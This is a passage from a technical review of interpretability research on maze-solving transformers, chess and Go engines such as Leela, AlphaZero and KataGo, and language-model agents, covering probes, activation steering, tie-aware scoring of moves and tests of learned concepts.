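Earlier work on small transformers trained only on mazes came closer to a causal test. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) wrote each maze as a list of connections between cells, followed by the start, the target and the path. They trained a linear probe for each side of each cell to predict whether there was a wall, using only the activations at the token that opens the path.

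These probes were more than 90 per cent accurate at the second layer of the best network. The outer walls inflate this a little, since they make up 24 of the 144 predictions on a 6×6 maze. Probe accuracy and the network's ability to solve mazes improved most at about the same time in training, which the paper calls "suggestive but incomplete" evidence that the network uses the map.

The same network often walked through walls. On new 6×6 mazes it reached the target 99.2 per cent of the time, but only 84.0 per cent of its paths stayed within the walls. On 7×7 mazes, which were larger than the full mazes in its training, the figures were 98.4 and 29.7 per cent. Either the network's map lacked the walls it crossed, or the map included them and the network crossed them anyway. Checking each crossed wall against the decoded map could show which, but Ivanitskiy and colleagues don't report doing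 so.

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) edited the map as well as reading it. They trained sparse autoencoders on two new networks, Stan and Terry, and used decision trees to find the features that indicated each connection. Terry had one feature per connection. Stan had a specific feature for each connection plus a general one shared by all connections. This may be why earlier attempts to edit such networks along a single probe direction had failed.

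The researchers added a connection by setting its feature to the highest value they had observed, and removed one by setting its feature to zero. An edit succeeded if the network then produced the correct path for the edited maze. In the small grid above, the test would be to open c2 in the network's representation of the maze and check that the agent goes right, down, down.

Adding connections worked better than removing them. Stan followed the edited maze in 35 per cent of additions and in none of the removals. However, the removals started from mazes with one more connection than Stan had seen in training, and Stan couldn't solve those even without an edit, so Terry's results are better evidence of the asymmetry. One possible reason removals work less well is that the connection is still in the input after its feature is removed, so later layers may be able to recover it.

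*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) has since extended this kind of test to general language models, changing answers about family relationships by editing what the model had stored. The equivalent test for a navigating agent like GPT-OSS-20B would be to correct the decoded map inside the network. If the agent in the small grid goes right because its map lacks the wall at c2, adding the wall to the map should make it go left.

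### Values that the agent doesn't act on

An agent can have the right map and still misjudge its moves, or judge them correctly and still choose a worse one. Luo and colleagues tried to separate these cases on 5×5 grids, using three language models, GPT-OSS-20B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The agent sees only the four neighbouring cells at each step, but the prompt lists everything seen so far. All three models often went back and forth between the same cells, and the smaller Qwen model reached the goal in 12.6 per cent of episodes.

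The value of a move is minus the length of the shortest route to the goal from the cell it leads to, assuming unseen cells are free. In one of the paper's examples, the agent is at (1, 1), the goal is at (1, 4), and the agent has just found an obstacle at (1, 2). Moving left or right leaves four steps and moving down leaves six, so the values are −4, −4 and −6. Ignoring the obstacle would give −4 for all three moves.

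A linear probe predicted the four values from the last token of the prompt, before the model had produced any reasoning or action. Luo and colleagues then compared the probe's top-ranked move and the agent's actual move with the best one:

| Model | Both right (%) | Only the agent right (%) | Only the probe right (%) | Both wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6 | 1.8 | 58.3 | 0.3 |
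| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2 | 0.1 | 37.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0 | 0.2 | 34.2 | 1.6 |

Almost every time the agent chose a worse move, the probe had ranked a better one first. The diagnosis for GPT-OSS-20B was very different on larger grids, where more than half of its mistakes were consistent with the decoded map. Larger grids may well cause more real misperceptions, but the probe was also much less accurate there, and a less accurate probe produces more apparent misperceptions regardless of what the agent represents.

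It is less certain that the models compute these values themselves. The prompt states where the goal is and which neighbouring cells are blocked, and a simple rule combining the two would probably choose well in most positions. The paper's baseline ignores obstacles, so comparing against it can't rule this out. A second probe, which predicted the distance to the goal from all 25 cells, is more convincing because it far outperformed the baseline on cells where known obstacles force a detour. The scoring may also be a little harsh, since it can mark an agent wrong for cautiously avoiding unseen cells, which is a defensible choice.

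To find out whether the values could guide the agent, Luo and colleagues first pushed the activations along the probe's own directions. This had limited and inconsistent effects. They then took pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one cell was free or blocked, and recorded the change in the decoded values, Δ*v*, and in the activations, Δ*h*. From these pairs they fitted a matrix *B* such that *B*Δ*v* ≈ Δ*h*. The new edit was

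*h*′ = *h* + α*B*δ*v*

where δ*v* is the desired change in the values and α sets the strength. In later layers, this moved the agent's preferences towards the probe's top-ranked move more reliably than random or shuffled edits of the same size.

They used the edit throughout 100 new grids, with these results:

| Model | Reached the goal (%) | Went back and forth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 → 30 | 85 → 64 |
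| GPT-OSS-20B | 58 → 64 | 43 → 38 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59 → 68 | 41 → 32 |

The first gain is substantial, but six more successes in 100 grids could be due to chance. When the agent proposed moving into a known obstacle or off the board, the researchers also replaced that move with the probe's best valid move. Some of the improvement may come from that replacement, unless they did the same in the unedited runs. In a simulated online shop, an action's value was the average reward over 40 sampled continuations. The edits raised the average reward there by 0.03 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

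The edit also doesn't separate values from beliefs. Marking a cell as blocked changes both the map and the values of the moves, and *B* may capture both changes. If the edit makes an agent turn around, the agent may have started using a value it was ignoring, or it may now believe there is a wall ahead.

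## When several moves are best, or the agent does not play the best one

To walk from the top-left corner of an open 3×3 grid to the bottom-right, an agent needs two moves right and two moves down. It can make them in any order, so there are six shortest paths, and both first moves are correct. A solver usually returns only one path. If the solver always returns right, right, down, down, and the agent always goes down, down, right, right, the agent plays perfectly but its first move never matches the solver's.

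Comparing moves on every square doesn't solve the problem. Four of the eight squares other than the goal have two best moves, and the solver gives only one of them. A perfect agent that always picks the other agrees with the solver on 50 per cent of squares. An agent that moves at random, but never into the edge, agrees on 39 per cent on average.

The benchmark Maze-Hard has this problem on a larger scale. It consists of 30×30 mazes with shortest paths of at least 110 steps, and the original scoring accepts only the one path stored with each maze. According to *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026), a maze can have between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰ equally short paths. Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, rescored two small networks, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model. These networks output a whole path at once, so they aren't agents, but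 the scoring problem is the same:

| Network | Matches stored path (%) | Finds any shortest path (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 16.7 | 84.6 |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 84.5 | 91.9 |

The stored paths seem to follow an arbitrary convention for breaking ties. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) describes a planner that always finds a shortest path. Fitting it to the training mazes set little more than the order in which it tries directions in a tie, and it then matched the stored path in every test maze. Davis and colleagues added rotated and reflected mazes to the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's training data, which scrambles this convention and probably explains why that model does so much worse on the stored paths. A probe trained on a solver's single path has the same difficulty, because it must learn the solver's way of breaking ties, which the agent has no reason to represent.

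### Four ways to handle ties

Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the exact value of making move *a* in position *s* and playing perfectly afterwards. The optimal-move set contains every move that is equally best:

optimal-move set = all *a* for which *Q*(*s*, *a*) = max over *b* of *Q*(*s*, *b*)

One remedy is to accept any of the best moves. In a maze, a move is best exactly when it shortens the shortest path to the goal by one step. A single search outwards from the goal gives the shortest distance from every square, without listing the paths. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) lists the shortest paths but stops at 50, which could reject correct answers in open mazes. For a probe, one would replace the single "best move" label with a yes-or-no label for each move.

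Accepting any best move as correct makes guessing easier. On the 3×3 grid, the random agent's average rises from 39 to 56 per cent, and on the starting square it can't be wrong. A floor calculated for the single-path labels is therefore too low.

Another option is to measure regret, which is exactly how much value a move loses compared with the best move. Regret is zero for every move tied for best, and it distinguishes small mistakes from large ones. Wrong answers from Davis and colleagues' network were nearly always paths that reached the goal but were slightly too long, most often by two steps. Pass-or-fail scoring treats such a path the same as one that never reaches the goal. But regret requires an exact value for every move, and the result depends on what the values measure.

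Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, compared Leela with endgame tablebases and counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result, for example from a win to a draw. They tested positions where such a mistake was possible. With king and rook against king, a strong version of Leela's policy made no mistakes in 24,692 positions. With a king and pawn on each side, it made 20,884 mistakes in 4.73 million positions, or 0.44 per cent. The perfect score in the rook ending doesn't show that the policy can win it, because a player can keep a won position indefinitely by moving the rook back and forth without giving mate. Haque and colleagues did not measure how often Leela keeps the win but moves further from mate, which they leave for future work.

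A researcher can also keep only positions with one correct answer. *Uni-MMMU* (2025) does this by generating mazes without loops, and Jenner and colleagues' chess puzzles each have one winning move. Any mismatch is then a real error, but these positions may be unrepresentative.

Discarding ties also removes some of the best positions for testing whether a probe decodes an agent's plan. A probe that only solves the maze can't determine which of six equally short paths the agent will take. If it predicts the right one, it must be using information about the agent, though this may be only a habit such as "down before right". *Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) measures such habits, for example by counting turns. On the 3×3 grid, two of the six paths have one turn, two have two and two have three. Comparing a plan probe with a baseline that uses only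 the agent's usual habits would show how much the probe adds.

The fourth remedy is to label positions with what the agent later does, as in the Sokoban studies. This avoids the problem of ties because the agent takes only one path, but the labels no longer indicate whether that path was good.

### Agents trained for a different objective

Suppose a chess agent can force mate in 3 moves or in 10. If its reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, both lines are worth 1 and it has no reason to prefer the faster one. Checking its moves against a distance-to-mate table would still count the slower win as an error.

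AlphaZero's training works this way. As Lovering and colleagues explain, it minimises

(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term compares the game's result *z* with the network's value estimate *v*. The second compares the policy **p** with the search's move probabilities **π**, and the third penalises large weights. No term includes the length of the game. In one won Hex position, the agent's estimated value was above 0.98 for most moves, so the estimates differed little between quick wins and slow ones. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the same thing may explain a move that commentators called slack in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol.

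Some similar agents do favor faster wins. *A Novel Approach to Solving Goal-Achieving Problems for Board Games* (2021) changed an AlphaZero-like method to prefer wins in the fewest moves. Together with another improvement to the search, this raised the number of 19×19 Go problems it solved from 36 to 68 out of 106. Leela's search can also add a small bonus for shorter wins, and Sandmann and colleagues list this bonus among the settings of the self-play run that produced their network's training data. A distance label is therefore a fairer test of Leela than of AlphaZero, though it still isn't Leela's objective.

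A bonus for speed also requires somebody to decide how much speed is worth compared with winning, as *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) points out. Discounts and step costs involve the same kind of choice. Suppose an agent can end an episode by collecting 5 points after 2 moves or 10 points after 20:

| Training objective | 5 points after 2 moves | 10 points after 20 moves | Better choice |
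|---|---|---|---|
| Total points | 5 | 10 | 10 points |
| Multiply by 0.97 per move | 4.70 | 5.44 | 10 points |
| Multiply by 0.95 per move | 4.51 | 3.58 | 5 points |
| Subtract 0.3 per move | 4.4 | 4.0 | 5 points |

A small change in the discount can change which move is best. A solver that ignores the discount could therefore mark an agent trained with a discount of 0.95 as wrong when it chose the best move. To avoid this, the solver should use the rewards, discount and step penalties from the agent's training. Even then, it does not account for the time an agent needs to compute a move. The Sokoban agent sometimes paces to gain that time, losing points as it does so.

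### Puzzles that Leela solves and then gets wrong

An agent can also fall short of its own objective. In the 2026 revision of their study, Sandmann and colleagues describe thousands of positions where Leela seems to find the best move partway through its computation but then chooses another.

They found these in the same layer-by-layer move probabilities that they compared with Stockfish's terms. For each layer, they computed the policy Leela would have if later layers added nothing and only their rescaling steps remained. Unlike some methods, theirs doesn't train a separate decoder for each layer. Such a decoder learns to reproduce the final output, which would tend to hide the disagreements they were looking for.

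The policies from earlier layers are weak players, but they aren't meaningless. When Sandmann and colleagues had them play each other, the policy from the first of the 15 layers was rated 609, the tenth 1,055 and the fourteenth 1,670. The full network was rated 2,268.

In one of their puzzles, White can sacrifice the queen on c8 with check and then give mate. The fourteenth layer still favours the sacrifice, but the output favours taking on a7, which loses:

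| Move | After layer 13 (%) | After layer 14 (%) | Output (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes c8 | 61.5 | 54.1 | 28.7 |
| Queen takes a7 | 12.4 | 23.1 | 63.7 |

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if its solution was Leela's top move in some intermediate layer but not in the output. They filtered Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had, and also required Leela to give more than 50 per cent probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been made. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved and that passed similar filters. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and Leela replaced it with a quiet move in 68.3 per cent.

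In 97.0 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value output gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move Leela chose. Both values come from positions where the move has already been made. In the puzzle position itself, the value output gives an average winning chance of only 21.6 per cent, compared with 63.0 per cent for solved puzzles. After the correct move, it rises to 75.6 per cent. Looking one move ahead and comparing values would therefore usually favour the solution, but this doesn't show that the solution was present while Leela was computing its policy.

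### Is the look-ahead still there?

Because there are many layers to read, some of the correct moves in earlier layers could be there by chance. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on the forgotten puzzles.

A probe predicted the square of the player's next move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles. In 85.9 per cent of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for a patching test, patching that square had a larger effect on the probability of the correct first move than 95 per cent of patches to random squares did.

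They then set to zero the attention weight that carries information from the later move's square to the first move's. They did this in 2,068 puzzles where they had found look-ahead by patching and the correct move ranked first in the second-to-last layer. The correct move fell from first place in 29.9 per cent of these puzzles, compared with only 9.8 per cent when they set the head's other 4,095 weights to zero.

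This is good evidence that many of the forgotten solutions depend on look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues treat the 29.9 per cent as a lower bound because information can also travel by other routes. In any single puzzle, the correct move may still have come from a simple preference for checks or captures.

### Steering against safety

The late layers generally favour safer moves, so Sandmann and colleagues tested whether this preference was causing safer moves to replace the solutions. They labelled safety with four of Stockfish 8's terms: the safety of each side's king and the threats each side makes. For each term *c*, they used the measure Δ*c* described earlier, the average change in *c* over the policy's moves.

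They next calculated how a small change in a layer's activations would alter Δ*c* for Leela's final policy. Averaging this over 10,000 positions from engine games, and over all 64 squares, gave one direction *v* per term and layer, which they scaled to length 1. The edit was

*h*′ = *h* + α*nv*

where *h* is the activations on a square, *n* is the average length of the activations in that layer, and α sets the strength. A negative α makes Leela choose moves that do less for the term. Unlike a probe's direction, *v* comes from its effect on the output, so it needn't correspond to anything Leela represents as "safety".

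The best edit was in the second-to-last layer, with α = −0.5, and made Leela give less priority to reducing the opponent's threats. On 10,000 general puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues repeatedly chose the edit's strength on one half and tested it on the other. The share solved rose from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, and random directions did much worse. The edit also recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, excluding the few that were also in the general set.

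The push is large, at half the average length of the activations. Besides bringing back lost solutions, it let Leela solve 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles that Leela had not solved at any layer. So it may work partly by making Leela more likely to play forcing moves, which are usually right in puzzles. In 98.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice.

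Sandmann and colleagues examined this explanation by measuring how well each Stockfish term identifies such moves. Terms that identified them better tended to work better for steering. But three of the four safety terms worked better than this relationship predicted, while the term for the safety of the player's own king worked only slightly better than predicted.

Another experiment supports the idea that late layers override the solution. Steering in the third layer towards attacking the opponent's king recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. The correct move's probability stayed close to its unsteered level through the middle of the network, and about three-quarters of the gain in log odds appeared only in the final layer. If the steering had worked by helping Leela find the solution, the gain should have appeared earlier.

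### Was Leela trained to prefer the safer move?

Leela's policy learns to match how often a search visits each move, not to solve puzzles. If that search visited quiet moves most often in these positions, Leela's choices would be correct by the standard it was trained on.

To rule this out, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on every forgotten puzzle, using the settings from the run that produced Leela's training data. On average, 93.1 per cent of the search's visits went to the solution, which was the most visited move in 99.4 per cent of puzzles. In 77.5 per cent of puzzles, the policy from the second-to-last layer was closer to this target distribution of visits than Leela's actual output was.

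The training target would therefore have been the solution. But Sandmann and colleagues think these positions most likely never came up in training, so Leela may have learned its caution from more typical positions where it was useful. The final layer also corrects mistakes as well as introducing them. Reading the policy one layer earlier gives the correct first move in 43.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, but in only 76.7 per cent of the puzzles that Leela solves.

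### Finding out why a match failed

When an agent's move doesn't match the supposed optimum, there are at least four possible causes:

| Cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | Calculate the value of every legal move | The agent's move is worth as much as the solver's |
| Different objective | Solve again with the agent's training rewards, discount and step costs | The agent's move is now among the best |
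| Missing computation | Read each layer's policy and patch the squares the correct line depends on | The correct move never leads, and patching has little effect |
| Overridden computation | Make the same checks, then remove or counteract the late step that lowers the correct move | The correct move led earlier, depended on those squares, and returns |

It makes sense to start with the first two tests because they don't require access to the network's activations. For the forgotten puzzles, Stockfish's evaluations make ties very unlikely. On average, Leela gave only 0.7 per cent of its probability to winning moves other than the solution. The training search rules out a different objective, because the search would have rewarded the solution.

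When nobody can recompute the objective exactly, a researcher can change the position so that the slower option leads to a worse result. Suppose an agent chooses a mate in 10 over a mate in 3. Leela's input includes the turn count for the 50-move rule, and a player can claim a draw when this count reaches 100. If the count is set to 90, the mate in 3 still wins because it takes five turns. The mate in 10 takes 19, so the opponent can claim a draw first unless the sequence includes a capture or a pawn move. An agent that had no reason to hurry should now switch to the mate in 3. If it doesn't, it may have missed the quick mate, or it may be ignoring the count.

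More search is a poor way to tell whether a computation is missing or overridden, because it can correct both. In one endgame that Haque and colleagues studied, Leela's policy gave 10.7 per cent to a queen move that draws and 9.7 per cent to the winning move. The value output rated the position after the winning move much higher, and the search corrected the mistake after a few simulations. In another endgame, both outputs favoured a king move that only draws, and the search needed about 12,000 simulations to find a win. The second case looks more like missing computation, but the first could be either, since the value output evaluated the position only after the move had been made. The full Leela engine solves 53.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles when its search can examine eight positions, and 99.1 per cent when it can examine 2,048.

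Missing computation is the hardest of the four to establish. An earlier layer may hold the correct answer in a form that the output part of the network can't read, and patching may miss it if the researcher chose the wrong squares. In the puzzles that steering solved although no layer had shown the answer, the answer may have been present but unreadable, or steering may just have pushed Leela towards the right kind of move.

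The most convincing test for overridden computation removes a specific step. Each of Leela's layers first passes information between squares and then processes each square separately. In 63.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution was still the top move after the last exchange between squares, so it must have lost its lead in the final per-square step.

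## Testing for concepts that no rule defines

A short program can find every fork in a chess position, because a fork is one piece attacking two others at once. But players also use concepts that no agreed program can identify, such as "the initiative" (being the side that makes the threats), "good shape" in Go (stones that work together efficiently) and "overextended" positions. An engine formula can only replace such a concept with a more exact one.

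Strong players don't always agree about cases either. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) showed 15 titled chess masters pairs of explanations for why one position was better than another. When two masters judged the same pair, they preferred the same explanation 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they had chosen at random.

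### A program for sente

In Go, the empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties. A move is *atari* if it leaves an opposing group with one liberty, so that the next move can capture it. A program can check this by counting liberties. A move is *sente* if the opponent has to answer it locally, which leaves the player free to choose where to play next. Since an atari threatens a capture, a first program for detecting sente might label every atari as sente.

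In the position below, X is Black, O is White, and Black plays at 1.

```
.  .  .  .  .
.  X  X  .  .
X  O  O  1  .
.  X  2  .  .
.  .  .  .  .
```

The two white stones now have one liberty, at 2. White can save them by playing there, and if nothing else on the board is urgent, the program is right to call the atari sente. But suppose 20 white stones in another corner will die unless White adds a stone there. White should then give up the two stones, and the atari isn't sente. These 25 points look the same in both cases, so a program that examines only them must get one case wrong.

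Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, collected 500 positions where an atari isn't sente. They required the opponent's best reply elsewhere to be at least 4 points better than saving the stones. On average, KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning at 3.8 per cent after the atari and 47.9 per cent after a better move elsewhere.

That rule is good for picking clear cases, but it would fail as a definition. Suppose White has a forcing move elsewhere that gains five points and only works now. White plays it, Black answers, and White comes back to save the two stones. The program labels the atari "not sente" because White's best reply was elsewhere, although White did have to deal with the atari.

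Chen and colleagues used the exact concept, atari, to test a language model trained on Go. They made 1,000 pairs of positions by moving one stone so that an atari was no longer an atari. The model labelled both positions correctly in only 14.6 per cent of pairs, and in 58.1 per cent it answered "atari" both times. These results would make it hard to believe a claim that the model understands when an atari is sente.

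More elaborate formulas have similar problems. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) defined "tension" as how much unsettled parts of the board depend on each other. They added stones at random points and recorded the changes in KataGo's forecast of who would control each area. They gave strong links to areas and groups whose forecasts changed together, and used the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links as the tension score. For most of the game, random play scored higher than professional or engine play, because random moves leave many weak groups. They needed two further measurements, the distance between moves and the number of captures, to distinguish professional play from random play.

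### Labels from players' comments

Players can also supply the labels. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, used 9,524 games of 19×19 Go that volunteers had reviewed for weaker players, with 458,182 comments. They labelled each position by whether its comment contained each of 30 common Go terms. They used 60 ordinary words, such as "the" and "question", as controls. They also wrote rules for four patterns: walls, cuts, eyes and ladders.

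They trained linear probes on every layer of two networks. One had learned to imitate moves from 228,000 games, and the other was ELF OpenGo, which learned by playing itself. These are some of the AUROCs for the best layer:

| Word in the comment | Rough meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Fuseki | The opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
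| Ko | Repeated capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Wall | Stones in a row | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Eye | Surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut | Move that separates two groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Overplay | Overly aggressive move | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Sente | The initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Shape | Quality of a group's arrangement | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The probes predicted Go terms better than control words, and predicted Go terms better from the trained imitation network than from one with random weights. Probes for Go terms usually did best in later layers, while those for the four rule-based patterns did best in early ones. Tomlin and colleagues take this as a sign that the later layers contain abstractions like those in the comments.

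The high scores may come largely from simple cues. "Fuseki" means the opening, so the number of stones on the board would predict it well, and pincers also occur mainly in the opening. One of the control words, "opponents", scored 0.89 on ELF OpenGo, higher than every Go term except "pincer".

The low scores are also hard to interpret, because reviewers' comments are unreliable labels. "Wall", "eye" and "cut" have both rule-based and comment-based labels, and their comment-based scores range from 0.64 to 0.74. The four rule-based patterns averaged 0.96 on one network and 0.98 on the other. Most of this gap probably comes from what reviewers choose to write. They often don't mention an eye that everyone can see, and they sometimes mention things that never happened in the game. The score of 0.66 for "sente" could therefore mean that the network barely represents sente, or that no probe could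 do much better with such labels. Having several reviewers comment on the same positions would show how well one person's comments predict another's, which would give a realistic ceiling for probe scores.

Ladders had by far the lowest score of the four rule-based patterns, which is odd because they follow an exact rule. Tomlin and colleagues point out that Go networks often handle ladders badly, and that their imitation network did too. But their label doesn't depend on who wins the ladder. It marks a group's last liberty if playing there would give the group exactly two liberties, so failing to follow a ladder across the board wouldn't directly make the label hard to decode. The "exactly two" condition may instead be hard for a linear probe to capture.

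A claim based on comments is wrong if a probe given only the move number and a few other simple facts predicts the comments as well as a probe given the network's activations, or if the activation probe fails on comments by new reviewers. Passing both tests would show that the activations help predict what people say about a position, but not that the network uses the concept.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts

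Comments can't label a concept that people don't have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts by comparing lines that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected. Let *z*⁺ₜ be the network's activations after *t* moves of the preferred line and *z*⁻ₜ the activations after *t* moves of a rejected one. A concept is a direction *v* such that

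*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every *t*

They chose the direction that met these conditions with the smallest total weight, so that it would depend on few activations. (A *v* of all zeros meets the conditions as printed, so the actual calculation presumably also required a minimum gap.) They used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, to avoid simple ideas.

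They then applied two filters. The first tested whether another network could learn the concept. This network, the student, was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions that fitted the concept. They trained it to copy AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of these positions, tested it on others, and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

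The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues kept a direction only if they could reconstruct it better from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 would survive both filters. The test measures novelty only relative to human games, so an idea that grandmasters know but seldom get to play could pass.

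Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions according to the study, then each tried to solve puzzles covering three or four concepts. After seeing AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, they tried new ones on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
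| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) to 24 of 51 (47 per cent). Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because any set of whole-number changes that fits this breakdown has a standard error of at least 0.32 across concepts. Even with the larger error, the gain would be unlikely to be pure luck.

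The bigger problem is that the study included a control for the student network but not for the grandmasters. It had no second group of grandmasters who saw AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions. If such a group had improved just as much, the gain would not have come from the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the participants may just have started looking for stranger moves, though they think players this strong are less likely to do so. They call the study a proof of concept.

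Even a well-controlled success would show only that the direction *v* picks out positions with something learnable in common, not that AlphaZero uses *v*. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the earlier preprint, pushed activations along concept directions, and AlphaZero got better at puzzles that called for the concept. But those concepts were known strategic themes with labelled puzzles. The same intervention on one of the new concepts would test more directly whether AlphaZero uses its direction. If it does, the intervention should change AlphaZero's moves mainly in positions that fit the concept.

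### Explaining KataGo's value with a few stones

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, took a different approach and tried to break down KataGo's evaluation of a position into contributions from small sets of stones. They chose ten stones, removed them in every possible combination, and ran KataGo's value network on all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 resulting boards. If *v*(*T*) is the log odds of a White win when only the chosen stones in *T* remain, the interaction of a set *S* is

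*I*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) *v*(*T*), summed over all subsets *T* of *S*

Suppose *v* is 0 with neither of two stones, 0.5 with only the first, 0.2 with only the second, and 1.5 with both. Their interaction is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.8, which is what the two stones together add beyond their separate effects. Zhou and colleagues call this an AND interaction. They also allow OR interactions, which contribute a fixed amount if any stone in the set is present.

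The sum of all the interactions reproduces KataGo's output exactly on all 1,024 boards, but a theorem guarantees this for any function, so we learn nothing about KataGo from the perfect fit. The testable claim is that a few interactions are enough. In 50 positions, more than 90 per cent of the interactions were small, and typically 100 to 250 per position mattered. To get this result, Zhou and colleagues corrected for unequal numbers of black and white stones and let each output shift by up to 0.38 in log odds, enough to change a 50 per cent chance of winning to 59 per cent. A list of 100 or more interactions for ten stones is also too long for anyone to learn from.

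They therefore looked for combinations of stones that appeared in many interactions. They scored each combination *T* by adding up |*T*|/|*S*| times the effect of every interaction *S* that contains it. Professional Go players helped choose 50 combinations and judged some of the results. In one game, the scores suggested that a white stone added little to its neighbours, and the players agreed that it was a wasted move. But the players couldn't see why, in the same game, one set of three stones scored +1.00 for White and an overlapping set scored −1.15.

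The players' judgement doesn't work as a test here, because Zhou and colleagues treat agreement as a sign that the method works and disagreement as a possible new insight into Go. The players were also co-authors. A fairer test would use the interactions from one position to predict how adding or removing the same stones in another position changes KataGo's value. In one example from the paper, three interactions that each involve three stones carry over to a second board, but one that involves eight stones doesn't. Measuring how often interactions carry over across many games would be a test that the explanations could fail.

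### Explanations written by language models

Recent work often asks a language model to describe the concept in words or code. Press and Golubev gave models boards that followed from Stockfish's best move and from a weaker one, and asked for a Python function that returned true only for the first kind. Many answers were useless descriptions, such as "Black has a pawn on d6", that happened to separate the examples. To catch these, the researchers tested each function on eight new boards of each kind and on eight "nearby negatives", where the player first follows the good line and then throws the advantage away. The score is the lowest of the three accuracies.

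Functions written directly by the language model Fable 5 averaged 3.1 per cent. Press and Golubev then had the model propose functions one at a time and kept those that were true more often in winning positions than in losing ones. For each test position, a fixed formula picked three of these functions, based on how well they separated winning from losing positions in general and how well they fitted the examples. The average rose to 29.6 per cent, the highest of the eight models they tested. But with eight boards in each set, a function that answered at random would average about 35 per cent. Real concepts can score lower because they often give the same answer for every board from one game, which earns a zero. The score is therefore better for exposing useless descriptions than for showing that a concept is right. Collections of functions with higher scores also agreed more often with Stockfish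 about which continuation was better, which gives the score some independent support.

The chess masters preferred the new method's explanations in 59.9 per cent of 232 choices, with a 95 per cent interval from 48.5 to 70.9. Press and Golubev say their score doesn't measure whether an explanation matches the engine's internal reasoning.

A more practical standard is whether the explanation helps somebody play. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) gave players descriptions of Stockfish's strategy in chess puzzles, then had Stockfish estimate their chance of winning, from 0 to 1, in the positions they reached. The language model o3 averaged 0.622 without help, 0.611 with only the names of the relevant concepts, such as "fork" or "king safety", and 0.813 with a description that was based on the engine's lines and included the moves.

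The results also depended on who used the descriptions. On another set of puzzles, 30 university students scored 0.437 without help, 0.531 with descriptions from a chess book and 0.513 with descriptions by o3, though o3's descriptions helped them more than the book's when the test covered only the opponent's best replies. When o3 was the player, its own descriptions helped more than the book's. An explanation can also help for the wrong reason. Descriptions that o3 wrote from the concept names alone raised a weaker model's score from 0.195 to 0.475, partly because o3 had added its own move suggestions.

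Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, connected a language model directly to the internal representations of a chess network. The resulting model, QUEEN, plays like a typical grandmaster and explains its moves. During training, it analyses the positions after its best candidate moves and combines these analyses into an explanation of the current position. That should improve the chess analysis in its explanations, but an accurate explanation of why a move is good may not describe why the network chose it. One could test this by editing the network's representation of, say, a threat to the king and checking whether the explanation and the choice of move both change.

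### Is usefulness enough?

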